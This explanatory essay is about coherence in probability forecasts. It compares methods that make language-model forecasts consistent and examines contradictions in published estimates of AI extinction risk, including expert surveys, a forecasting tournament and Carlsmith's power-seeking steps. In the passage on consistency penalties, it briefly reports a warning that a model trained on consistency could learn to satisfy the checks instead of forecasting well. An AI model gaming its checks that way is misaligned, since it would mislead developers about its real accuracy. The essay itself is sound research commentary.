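Paleka and colleagues then tried to use the checks to improve forecasts, with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes related questions, puts them all to the same model, adjusts the answers to make them coherent and returns the new answer to the original question. For a question and its rewording, the adjusted answer is the average of the two answers in log-odds. The system can also repeat the process, adjusting each answer in the same way before combining them. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 model calls per question, and four rounds take 49⁴, or nearly six million.

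The researchers therefore tested only a few versions, all built on the small model GPT-4o-mini. These are the results on news questions.

| Related questions used | Contradictions of the targeted kind | All ten kinds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposite, one round | 0.036 → 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Opposite, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording, one round | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
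| Rewording, four rounds | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Weighted parts, one round | 0.015 → 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
| Weighted parts, four rounds | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version reduced the contradictions it targeted. But repairing opposites increased contradictions overall and made the forecasts about 9% worse. After four rounds, contradictions between single events and their combinations were almost six times as large as before. The other two versions improved the Brier score by 5% to 8%, and using weighted parts reduced all ten kinds of contradiction.

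Paleka and colleagues conclude that the system doesn't reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on checks it doesn't target. The two better results may have little to do with coherence, because both versions combine several answers to what is in effect the same question, and averaging reduces random error even without making the answers consistent. To separate the effect of averaging from that of coherence, the researchers would have needed a version that asked the original question several times and averaged the answers.

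The winner of a Metaculus contest for forecasting bots had its model consider options beyond the yes and no in the question, according to Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. For example, when the question was whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, the model also considered the summer and winter. This is weak evidence that asking related questions helps, because a contest winner usually differs from its rivals in many ways.

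### Reconciling the reasoning as well as the numbers

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of removing contradictions from the same forecasts, which earlier work had not done. They used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and the rest from regularly updated datasets such as economic statistics. The two groups count equally in the results.

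The process had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote questions related to each original: its opposite, a set of rival outcomes that completed a partition, and a chain of narrower and wider events. Not every question had all three, and the average group contained seven questions, including the original.
2. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. It could search for news published before the question's release date, and it gave its reasons along with a probability.
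3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the questions, probabilities and reasons in a group and gave a new probability for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model on earlier ForecastBench questions, giving roughly equal weight to a low Brier score, few contradictions and small differences from GPT-5.1's first answers.

Another language model checked the groups, because an invalid group would have made the forecasts fit a false rule. It rejected 35 of the 404 proposed partitions but hardly any of the opposites. The researchers then read 50 approved groups of each kind and found no mistakes.

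In GPT-5.1's first answers, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For a partition, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the total was typically off by 47 points. The next table shows how much each method changed these contradictions and the Brier score, which started at 0.152.

| Method | Brier score | Contradictions in opposites and partitions | Contradictions in nested events |
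|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction had the worst Brier scores, and the trained model clearly beat both. The trained model also scored better than averaging ten runs, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and averaging needs no related questions or training. Pushing every answer further from 50%, the kind of correction that helped underconfident intelligence analysts, made these forecasts 1.7% worse.

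The last row comes close to comparing a forecaster who resolves their own contradictions with a formula that resolves them, a comparison that is missing for human judges. GPT-5.1 was given the questions, its first probabilities and the rules they had to follow, and was told to reassess each event rather than just shift the numbers until they fitted. Its revisions were worse than its first answers, while projection improved on them. But the prompt didn't include the reasons or news behind the first answers, and GPT-5.1 might have done better with that information.

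### Why projection helped so little

Projection is guaranteed to improve accuracy over the whole set of answers, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions. A typical group also contained six related questions that weren't scored, so the answers to those could improve while the original forecast got worse.

The published figures show that this happened on a large scale. Yuan and colleagues could also score the answers to the opposite questions, because their outcomes follow from those of the originals. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the opposites, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals, for an average of 0.164. Projecting each pair of answers so that they total 100% lowers their average squared error by a quarter of the squared gap between their original total and 100%, whatever the outcome. The squared gap averaged 0.047, so projection would have lowered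 the average score by 0.012, to 0.152, which is the same as the score on the original questions alone.

After projection, the two answers in a pair always have the same error, so the original questions and their opposites would both have scored 0.1524. That is slightly worse than the originals' earlier score of 0.1517, so the guaranteed gain would have come entirely from the opposites. The 2.8% improvement from full projection must therefore have come from the partitions and the nested events.

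ArbitrageForecaster may also have done worse when it used answers to opposite questions because those answers were less accurate. If two answers have independent errors that average zero, averaging the answers improves on the first only when the second's error variance is less than three times the first's. GPT-4o-mini's answers to opposite questions may have exceeded that limit, but Paleka and colleagues don't report how accurate they were.

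Projection also treats every contradiction alike, whether it comes from random variation or from a stable mistake. Averaging ten runs separates the two, because it should remove 90% of the squared gap that comes from independent random variation and none of the rest. It removed 76% of the squared gap for opposites but only 21% for partitions, so about 85% of the gap was random for opposites, compared with about a quarter for partitions. Averaging repeated answers therefore largely reduces the contradiction when a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, but it helps much less when a model gives too much probability to each of five rival outcomes. Support theory and the noise model predict that people also give too much to each rival.

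### Where the extra accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Brier score | Contradictions in opposites and partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of the original question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 reads the same material | −5.8% | −18% |
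| No reasoning, only questions and probabilities | −2.7% | −82% |

Training without a reward for consistency produced forecasts at least as accurate as training with one, and the difference was well within chance, so the reward can't explain why the forecasts improved. But contradictions fell much further with the reward. A user who needs numbers that fit together, for a budget or an insurance model, could therefore have them without a measurable loss of accuracy.

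Without the reasoning, the trained model removed almost as many contradictions as before but gained only 2.7%, about the same as projection. It could still identify which answers conflicted and had been trained on past outcomes, but it had no evidence for deciding which answer to trust. The untrained GPT-5.1 left most of the contradictions in place but gained twice as much because it could read the reasoning.

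Related questions were also unnecessary. A model trained on ten runs of the original question did almost as well as one trained on a group of different questions. Yuan and colleagues had expected related questions to bring in different evidence. In their example, a model might use evidence about party politics to forecast whether a candidate wins by at least 1%, and evidence about the economy to forecast a 5% win. Ten separate searches on one question apparently turn up nearly as varied evidence.

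The extra accuracy thus seems to have come from pooling the evidence from several searches. But no variant gave the trained model the reasoning from only a single run, so some of the gain may come from rereading one set of reasons after training had improved the model's predictions of how such questions turn out. The 5.8% gain without any training suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

The conclusion also depends on the size and kind of contradictions. GPT-5.1's answers were highly inconsistent, yet making them coherent helped little. Projection would have even less room to improve the answers of a newer model with smaller contradictions. However, the test didn't include conditional probabilities, and checks on those tracked accuracy best in Paleka and colleagues' comparison.

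### Training on outcomes alone

If better forecasters contradict themselves less, training a model for accuracy might also make it more coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this on the open model Qwen3-8B in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the model's answer was right and how well its stated confidence matched the result, but not on whether its answers were consistent with each other.

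The trained model became competitive with much larger ones on new questions. The researchers also gave it Paleka and colleagues' long-range test, whose events resolve as late as 2028. The main text reports that contradictions fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on the other, but the detailed results show reductions of only 15% and 4%.

Even the smaller average combines very different results. On the guaranteed-profit measure, contradictions between single events and their combination fell by 75%, while those between an event and its opposite grew by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063. That increase is roughly the difference between giving both a 60% chance and giving both a 62% chance. Chandak and colleagues don't explain it. One possible reason is that the model had little practice with negated questions, since only about 2,000 of the roughly 54,000 training questions were yes-or-no.

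Yuan and colleagues' model also became more consistent when trained without the consistency reward. Training on outcomes, combined with presenting related questions side by side, cut the squared gaps by 52% for opposites and 67% for partitions. Training for accuracy therefore tends to make forecasts somewhat more coherent, but neither experiment came close to removing the contradictions.

### Rewards that need no outcomes

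Outcomes are a poor training signal because many arrive years later and each is a noisy guide to the right probability. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will look wrong about three times in ten. Lee and colleagues add that yes-or-no questions can reward guessing, since a model that doesn't understand the event will often be right anyway. They propose extra rewards for consistent reasoning and for answering related questions. They wrote a position paper, and the idea still needs to be tested experimentally.

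*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a consistency requirement to a model's successive answers. The model answers a question, the answer is added to the prompt, and the model answers again. If the model is coherent, its probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because its own output adds no new information. Suppose a model gives "yes" 60%. If it would move to 80% after generating a "yes" and to 30% after a "no", its expected next probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, which matches its current one. If it would move to only 45% after a "no", the expected value is 66%, so its probabilities are inconsistent. The paper finds such drift in the early rounds and more stable answers later. It then tunes the model with a penalty on the drift so that the answers settle sooner. The settled answer can still be wrong, because the requirement doesn't compare it with anything outside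 the model.

Like Andrews and Sarkar, Andrews (2026) proposes a broader penalty in *Revealed Rationality*, based on the largest Dutch-book profit that a model's answers allow. A developer would divide the possibilities into basic cases, such as rain in Boston but not in New York, and ask the model for the probabilities of many combinations of them. Because the developer knows how the combinations relate, a computer can calculate the penalty quickly.

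If the Dutch-book penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction. Paleka and colleagues' ten checks don't provide this guarantee because they test only particular rules, and results from ArbitrageForecaster showed that reducing violations of one rule can increase violations of others. Andrews extends the approach to choices, penalizing purchases or investments that no consistent set of preferences could explain. Developers would have to keep the model in one role throughout a batch of questions, since answers given as a pessimist need not be consistent with answers given as an optimist.

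There is almost no evidence on whether these proposals improve accuracy. The best available test is again Yuan and colleagues' comparison of training with and without the consistency reward, which found no difference, but their model also learned from outcomes. A consistency reward might matter more on questions where outcomes are unavailable. Its supporters most want to use it on those questions, but it is also hardest to check there whether the forecasts have improved.

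### The objection that a model can be consistently wrong

A penalty for contradictions only compares a model's answers with each other, so a model can avoid it without learning anything about the world. Andrews accepts this, noting that a model could pass every test with terrible beliefs and goals, and presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the checks instead of forecasting well. They suggest using an adversary that keeps writing new checks it predicts the model will fail. This would make evasion harder, because it is difficult to answer many kinds of question consistently without a consistent picture of the world, but that picture could still be wrong.

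Researchers met the same problem earlier when they looked for truth inside language models. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity without telling it which statements are true. The classifier reads the activity for a statement and for its negation, and produces a probability for each. Training penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and it also penalises a lack of confidence. Without the second penalty, 50% for both would be a perfect solution. Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be the property that best met both conditions, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.

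Critics replied that many properties other than truth meet these conditions equally well. If a character in the text has an opinion on every statement, a classifier that gives 99% to whatever the character believes and 1% to the negation gets an almost perfect score, even if the character is always mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that classifiers can, in practice, pick up a character's opinion or an irrelevant word added to the text. Extra conditions might narrow the search, but each would have to come from some knowledge of how truth differs from other consistent properties.

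Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero, combines the two sources of information. As Potash describes it, the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of statements, including unobserved explanations of the data, and the Explainer proposes explanations. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can estimate the probability of each explanation, answer the question under each one and average the answers, weighted by those probabilities. The designers expect the direct answers to be incoherent sometimes and introduced the averaging partly for that reason. The training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among the explanations.

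When the direct and averaged answers conflict, penalizing the contradiction doesn't by itself determine which should change. In Scientist AI, the change is meant to depend on the data, because the objective is minimized only by the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior beliefs and the evidence. Always answering 50%, or always siding with one character, wouldn't minimize it.

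This answers the objection in principle, as long as the prior is reasonable and training gets close to the minimum. Agreement between the direct and averaged answers doesn't show that training has come close to the minimum, since Potash found that ordinary models were often wrong even when the two agreed closely. Those models hadn't been trained this way, so the finding isn't evidence of how well the objective works. To measure that, developers could train the same Predictor with and without the penalty on inconsistency and score both versions on events whose outcomes are known.

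## What does this mean for estimates of risk from AI?

Published estimates of risk from AI contain some real contradictions, but many of the largest gaps between them arise because different questions were asked or different people answered. When a contradiction is real, correcting it with a formula can erase a risk that the forecaster believes in, so it is better to ask more questions.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

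### Why outcomes are little help

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

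Waiting won't settle the disagreement. If humanity doesn't survive to 2100, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does, the expert will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecaster 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecaster by a factor of only 1.03.

Shorter-term questions from the tournament haven't settled it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. More questions resolve in 2030, but most forecasts of existential risk by that date were very low, as the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* points out. If no catastrophe happens by then, we will learn little about who was right.

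The tournament therefore rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar calls this method reciprocal scoring. The best predictors gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But Hadshar notes in a companion article on AI risk that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better.

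Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has no good comparison class, and that people looking for one have used cases as distant as the extinction of animal species. Making the probabilities coherent wouldn't answer this objection.

Coherence is one of the few checks available today, but it allows a huge range of estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun could both be coherent, even though Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and LeCun considers it effectively zero (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025).

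### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
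| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 122 years.

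Some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and answering those first may have made people think harder about obstacles. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

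Disruption alone could explain the gap only if respondents thought it very likely. Suppose they gave full automation of occupations a 20% chance by 2047. To reconcile that with a 50% chance if science continues undisturbed, they would have to give a 60% chance to a disruption severe enough to prevent automation by then.

The averages come from 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so they don't prove that any one person held both views. An analyst who forced the two forecasts to agree would get a date between 2047 and 2116, which wouldn't answer either question if people took one to be about feasibility and the other to be about adoption.

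A different comparison in the same survey gives cleaner evidence of incoherence. Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. They asked the other half for the chance that it would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. Both groups were asked about the same event and were assigned at random, so the form of the question must have caused most of the difference. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

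### A narrower catastrophe that seems likelier

Each survey respondent also saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. All three counted permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as equivalent to extinction.

| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
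| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey found the same medians. A more specific story seems to have raised the estimate, as with the forecasters in Istanbul who rated an invasion and a diplomatic break together as more likely than the break alone.

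Each respondent also had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines able to do every task will exist. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", was 9%.

The mean for this category is lower than those in the table, though it should be higher because the category includes extinction and the question assumes that very capable machines exist. Mostly the same people gave both sets of answers. The required total may have lowered the estimate by making people leave room for good outcomes. But the wording also differed, and we can't use any outcome to judge whether 9% or 16% is closer to the truth.

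### What the tournament's medians prove

A survey after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year. One question called this "transformative AI" and gave a deadline of 2070, while another omitted the label and gave a deadline of 2100. Hadshar reports the median answers to both questions.

| Group | By 2070, labelled transformative AI | By 2100, no label |
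|---|---|---|
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |

Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the right-hand column should never be lower. If every person had followed this rule, the medians would have too. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least one person in each group must have contradicted themselves, though we can't tell from the medians how many did.

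Projection would set both of the AI experts' medians to 10%. But if the experts hadn't thought about AI when the question mentioned only growth, they should raise the 5% and keep the 15%.

Other answers from the tournament pass the available checks only because the survey left out a question. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply will arrive by 2070, and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if it does. Together these contribute 0.13% to the total risk. Their overall forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, which leaves 0.095% for worlds where such AI hasn't arrived by 2070. Since they gave those worlds an 87% chance, the implied risk within them is 0.11%. The survey didn't ask for that risk, so the other answers would have been consistent with almost any overall forecast above 0.13%.

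Adding up medians can also make a group's forecasts look contradictory when no member's forecasts are. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters sum to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. They may have allowed for unlisted causes, but medians needn't add up even without them. If three people each give a different threat a 3% chance and the other two no chance, the median for each threat is zero, but the median of their totals is 3%.

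### Two percent or one in thirty million

Very small probabilities are a further problem because people rarely have practice with them. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a related survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

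That is 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. An institute staff member expects a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are more fluent with probabilities. An effect a thousandth as large would still change a risk estimate by a factor of 600.

Making these answers coherent doesn't reveal what the graduates believe, because the result depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the two probabilities directly gives 1%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 1 in 38,000, almost 400 times lower.

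### Disagreement is not incoherence

Many contrasting estimates of AI risk come from different people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. The gap shrank over longer horizons, so part of the dispute is about timing. Projection could merge the groups' forecasts into one, but it isn't a way to judge which group had the better arguments.

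Other surveys have asked different people different questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the attendees' median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. This doesn't contradict the AI researchers' 5%, because the attendees had chosen to come and were asked to assume that AI development continues unimpeded.

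A reader can also create a contradiction by overlooking a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median date for that agreement was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% × 50%), and it reaches 50% only around 2057.

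LEAP defined this milestone as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. That is easier than the milestone in the AI researchers' survey, which required AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet LEAP's date is later than that survey's 2047. Both forecasts can still be sincere and coherent, since they came from different people in different years, and LEAP asked when a majority of its panel would agree that the milestone had been reached.

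Such framings can also mislead the organisers. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after an error over a question that asked people to predict others' judgments. A later wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is better suited to checking coherence. It asked panelists about a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity from any source, and about one that AI directly causes. The first includes the second, so a panelist who rates the AI catastrophe as likelier has given incoherent estimates, and differences between respondents can't be the reason because both estimates come from the same person.

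### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke down the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The steps concern advanced AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares his answers with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

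| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
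| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six steps | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' stated probability is about five times the product of their steps, but they could all still be coherent. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps probabilities of 100% and 10%, a second gives 10% and 100%, and a third gives 10% and 10%. If each multiplies correctly, their results are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median is 10%. The median for each step is also 10%, and multiplying those two medians gives 1%.

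Carlsmith published the forecasts that 21 superforecasters each made alone before they discussed the questions. Twelve of them gave an overall probability close to the product of the probabilities they gave for the steps. But one forecaster gave an overall probability of 5%, although the probabilities that forecaster gave for the steps multiply to 0.007%.

That forecaster gave the last three steps 7%, 5% and 6%. These look more like the chances of the whole scenario getting that far than the chances of each step given the earlier ones. If so, the forecaster meant the overall estimate of 5%, and contradicted it because they misread the question about the steps. A form that collected only the steps and multiplied them would then have produced a coherent estimate 700 times lower than the forecaster intended.

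### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

One argument for a step-by-step estimate is that it shows where people disagree. Carlsmith's first three steps multiply to 21%, compared with 42% for the superforecasters. The last three multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters thus thought it more likely that dangerous systems will be tempting to build, but were far more optimistic about what happens next. The overall estimates, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, don't show this difference.

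Splitting the estimate into steps also lets readers replace a number they disagree with. Carlsmith considers the last step largely a matter of philosophy and is less willing to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the forecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Critics reply that splitting a forecast into many steps makes the final probability too low, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may avoid giving any step a probability near 100%, or may fail to judge each step as if the earlier ones had happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. Each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each step is 50% likely on its own, and multiplying those probabilities gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, because each step that happens is evidence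 that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely.

Good Judgment, the company that surveyed the superforecasters, asked them whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the probability they would otherwise have given. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's original report and raised the same worry, gave probabilities for the steps that multiply to 44% but an overall probability of 65%.

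Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also objects to the direction of the argument. Listing the steps that must all happen for a catastrophe makes safety the default, since disaster is prevented if any step fails to happen. One could instead list what humanity must achieve to become safe, and then failing at any item would leave it in danger. Dividing the question can also bias estimates upward. Support theory predicts that listing separate routes to catastrophe will raise the total, because people assign some probability to each route named. A low product and a high sum may both result from how someone divided the question.

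### How projection can erase a risk

Suppose a judge gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe. Asked separately about the only three routes to it, which can't happen together, the judge gives 1%, 3% and 2%. These sum to 6%, four percentage points more than the direct estimate. Squared-distance projection removes the gap by changing all four numbers by one point each, raising the direct estimate to 3% and lowering the routes to 0%, 2% and 1%.

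| Repair | Total | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Squared-distance projection | 3% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Smallest squared change in log-odds | 4.41% | 0.85% | 2.05% | 1.51% |
| Trust the total, shrink the routes | 2% | 0.33% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Trust the routes, add them up | 6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |

Projection has cut the probability of route A to zero, though the judge considered it a real possibility. A government that used these numbers to divide a safety budget might spend nothing on that route. Projection does this because a fall from 1% to 0% adds the same squared distance as a fall from 51% to 50%. The guaranteed improvement in Brier score is only 0.0001.

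On a log-odds scale, a probability of zero is infinitely far away, so a repair on that scale can't reduce any route to zero. It also lowers the smallest route the least. Route A falls by 0.15 points and route B by 0.95, whereas projection takes a full point from each. But the log-odds repair more than doubles the judge's direct estimate, and it lacks projection's guarantee of a better Brier score. If no catastrophe happens, it raises the total squared error from 0.0018 to 0.0027, while projection lowers it to 0.0014. If route A happens, the log-odds repair does better than projection.

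The same four answers can thus support a total of 2%, 3%, 4.4% or 6%. Calculation alone can't settle which total to use, because that depends on why the answers conflict. The judge may have forgotten route B when giving the total, or may have counted the same disaster under two routes. In either case, asking the judge makes more sense than settling on a number in between.

### Language models that play the experts

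Researchers have begun to use language models to produce these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says this is appealing because few people understand both AI development and the area at risk, and formal sessions with them are expensive. The report calls it promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with people's estimates or with known answers, but it also cites evidence that models can be unreliable when they supply starting probabilities. A high correlation doesn't establish accuracy, because a model that doubled every correct probability would still correlate perfectly with the truth.

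*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required thousands of estimates of how much AI would help attackers. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of different cybersecurity experts to imitate. They asked it for an initial estimate, then for a confidence interval and its implications. They also tried pooling the answers and having the model estimate again, but this second round did not significantly improve quality, so they used only one.

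One possible reason is that a single model produced all the imitated experts, so each had little information that the others lacked. Averaging their answers can reduce random variation, but it won't remove errors they share. A human cybersecurity expert also reviewed every estimate for implausible values, but that check wouldn't catch a wrong estimate that looked plausible.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes four tests of such a simulated panel. The researchers checked whether it could predict how hard cybersecurity exercises were, whether its estimates of AI's help to attackers rose with the difficulty of the exercises, and whether its trends resembled those of human experts. They also varied the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences. This last test checks coherence, because an attack shouldn't become more likely to succeed when the defences improve.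 It doesn't require data on real attacks, but a model whose probabilities were all ten times too high would still pass it.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, with anonymous feedback between rounds. It focuses on testing panels of language models before anyone relies on them. Such testing matters because earlier research cited in the paper found that models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were biased upward.

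Risk models link many events, which makes consistency harder. Andrews and Sarkar compared equal-sized sets of questions about stock returns and found that GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions were more closely linked. The effect was small, about 0.1 cents per dollar staked for questions linking two stocks and 0.2 cents for those linking two days. But it suggests that a model's answers about separate parts of a risk may be less consistent with each other than a few simple checks would indicate.

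### Safeguards that the evidence supports

An analyst who uses a language model to estimate risk should ask it related questions both together and in separate conversations. Asking them together removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions, but a poorly informed model can also make its numbers consistent when it sees all the questions. Separate conversations show what it answers without seeing the related questions. In the example with three routes, if the total rose from 2% to 6% when the routes were listed beside it, the analyst would know that the list had raised the estimate.

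Rewording a question tells an analyst more than repeating it, because a model may give the same answer every time it sees the same words. For small risks, the wordings should include both percentages and "1 in X", since that change, together with some examples, greatly shifted the public's median estimate. If a model's answers differ 100-fold between the two forms, an analyst should report the range rather than a single number adjusted for coherence.

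The analyst should also publish the original answers beside any repaired ones. Readers can then try a different repair, or notice that somebody misread a question, as one of Carlsmith's superforecasters apparently did. If the analyst published only the repaired answers, readers would see consistent probabilities for three routes to catastrophe, one of them 0%, and wouldn't know that the judge originally gave different answers.

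Finally, someone should read the reasoning behind each contradiction before changing a number. In Yuan and colleagues' test, a model trained to do this improved forecasts more than projection did. But the model learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, and there are no such outcomes for human extinction, so the gain may not carry over. Reading the reasoning can still expose mistakes that no formula could find. If route A turns out to be a cyberattack that cuts off food supplies, and route B is any collapse of the food supply, then A is part of B, and adding the two counts A twice. The routes then imply a total of 5%, from B and C alone, instead of 6%. The judge's direct answer of 2% would still conflict with the 3% for route B, but it would be wrong to adjust the numbers so that all three routes add up to the total.
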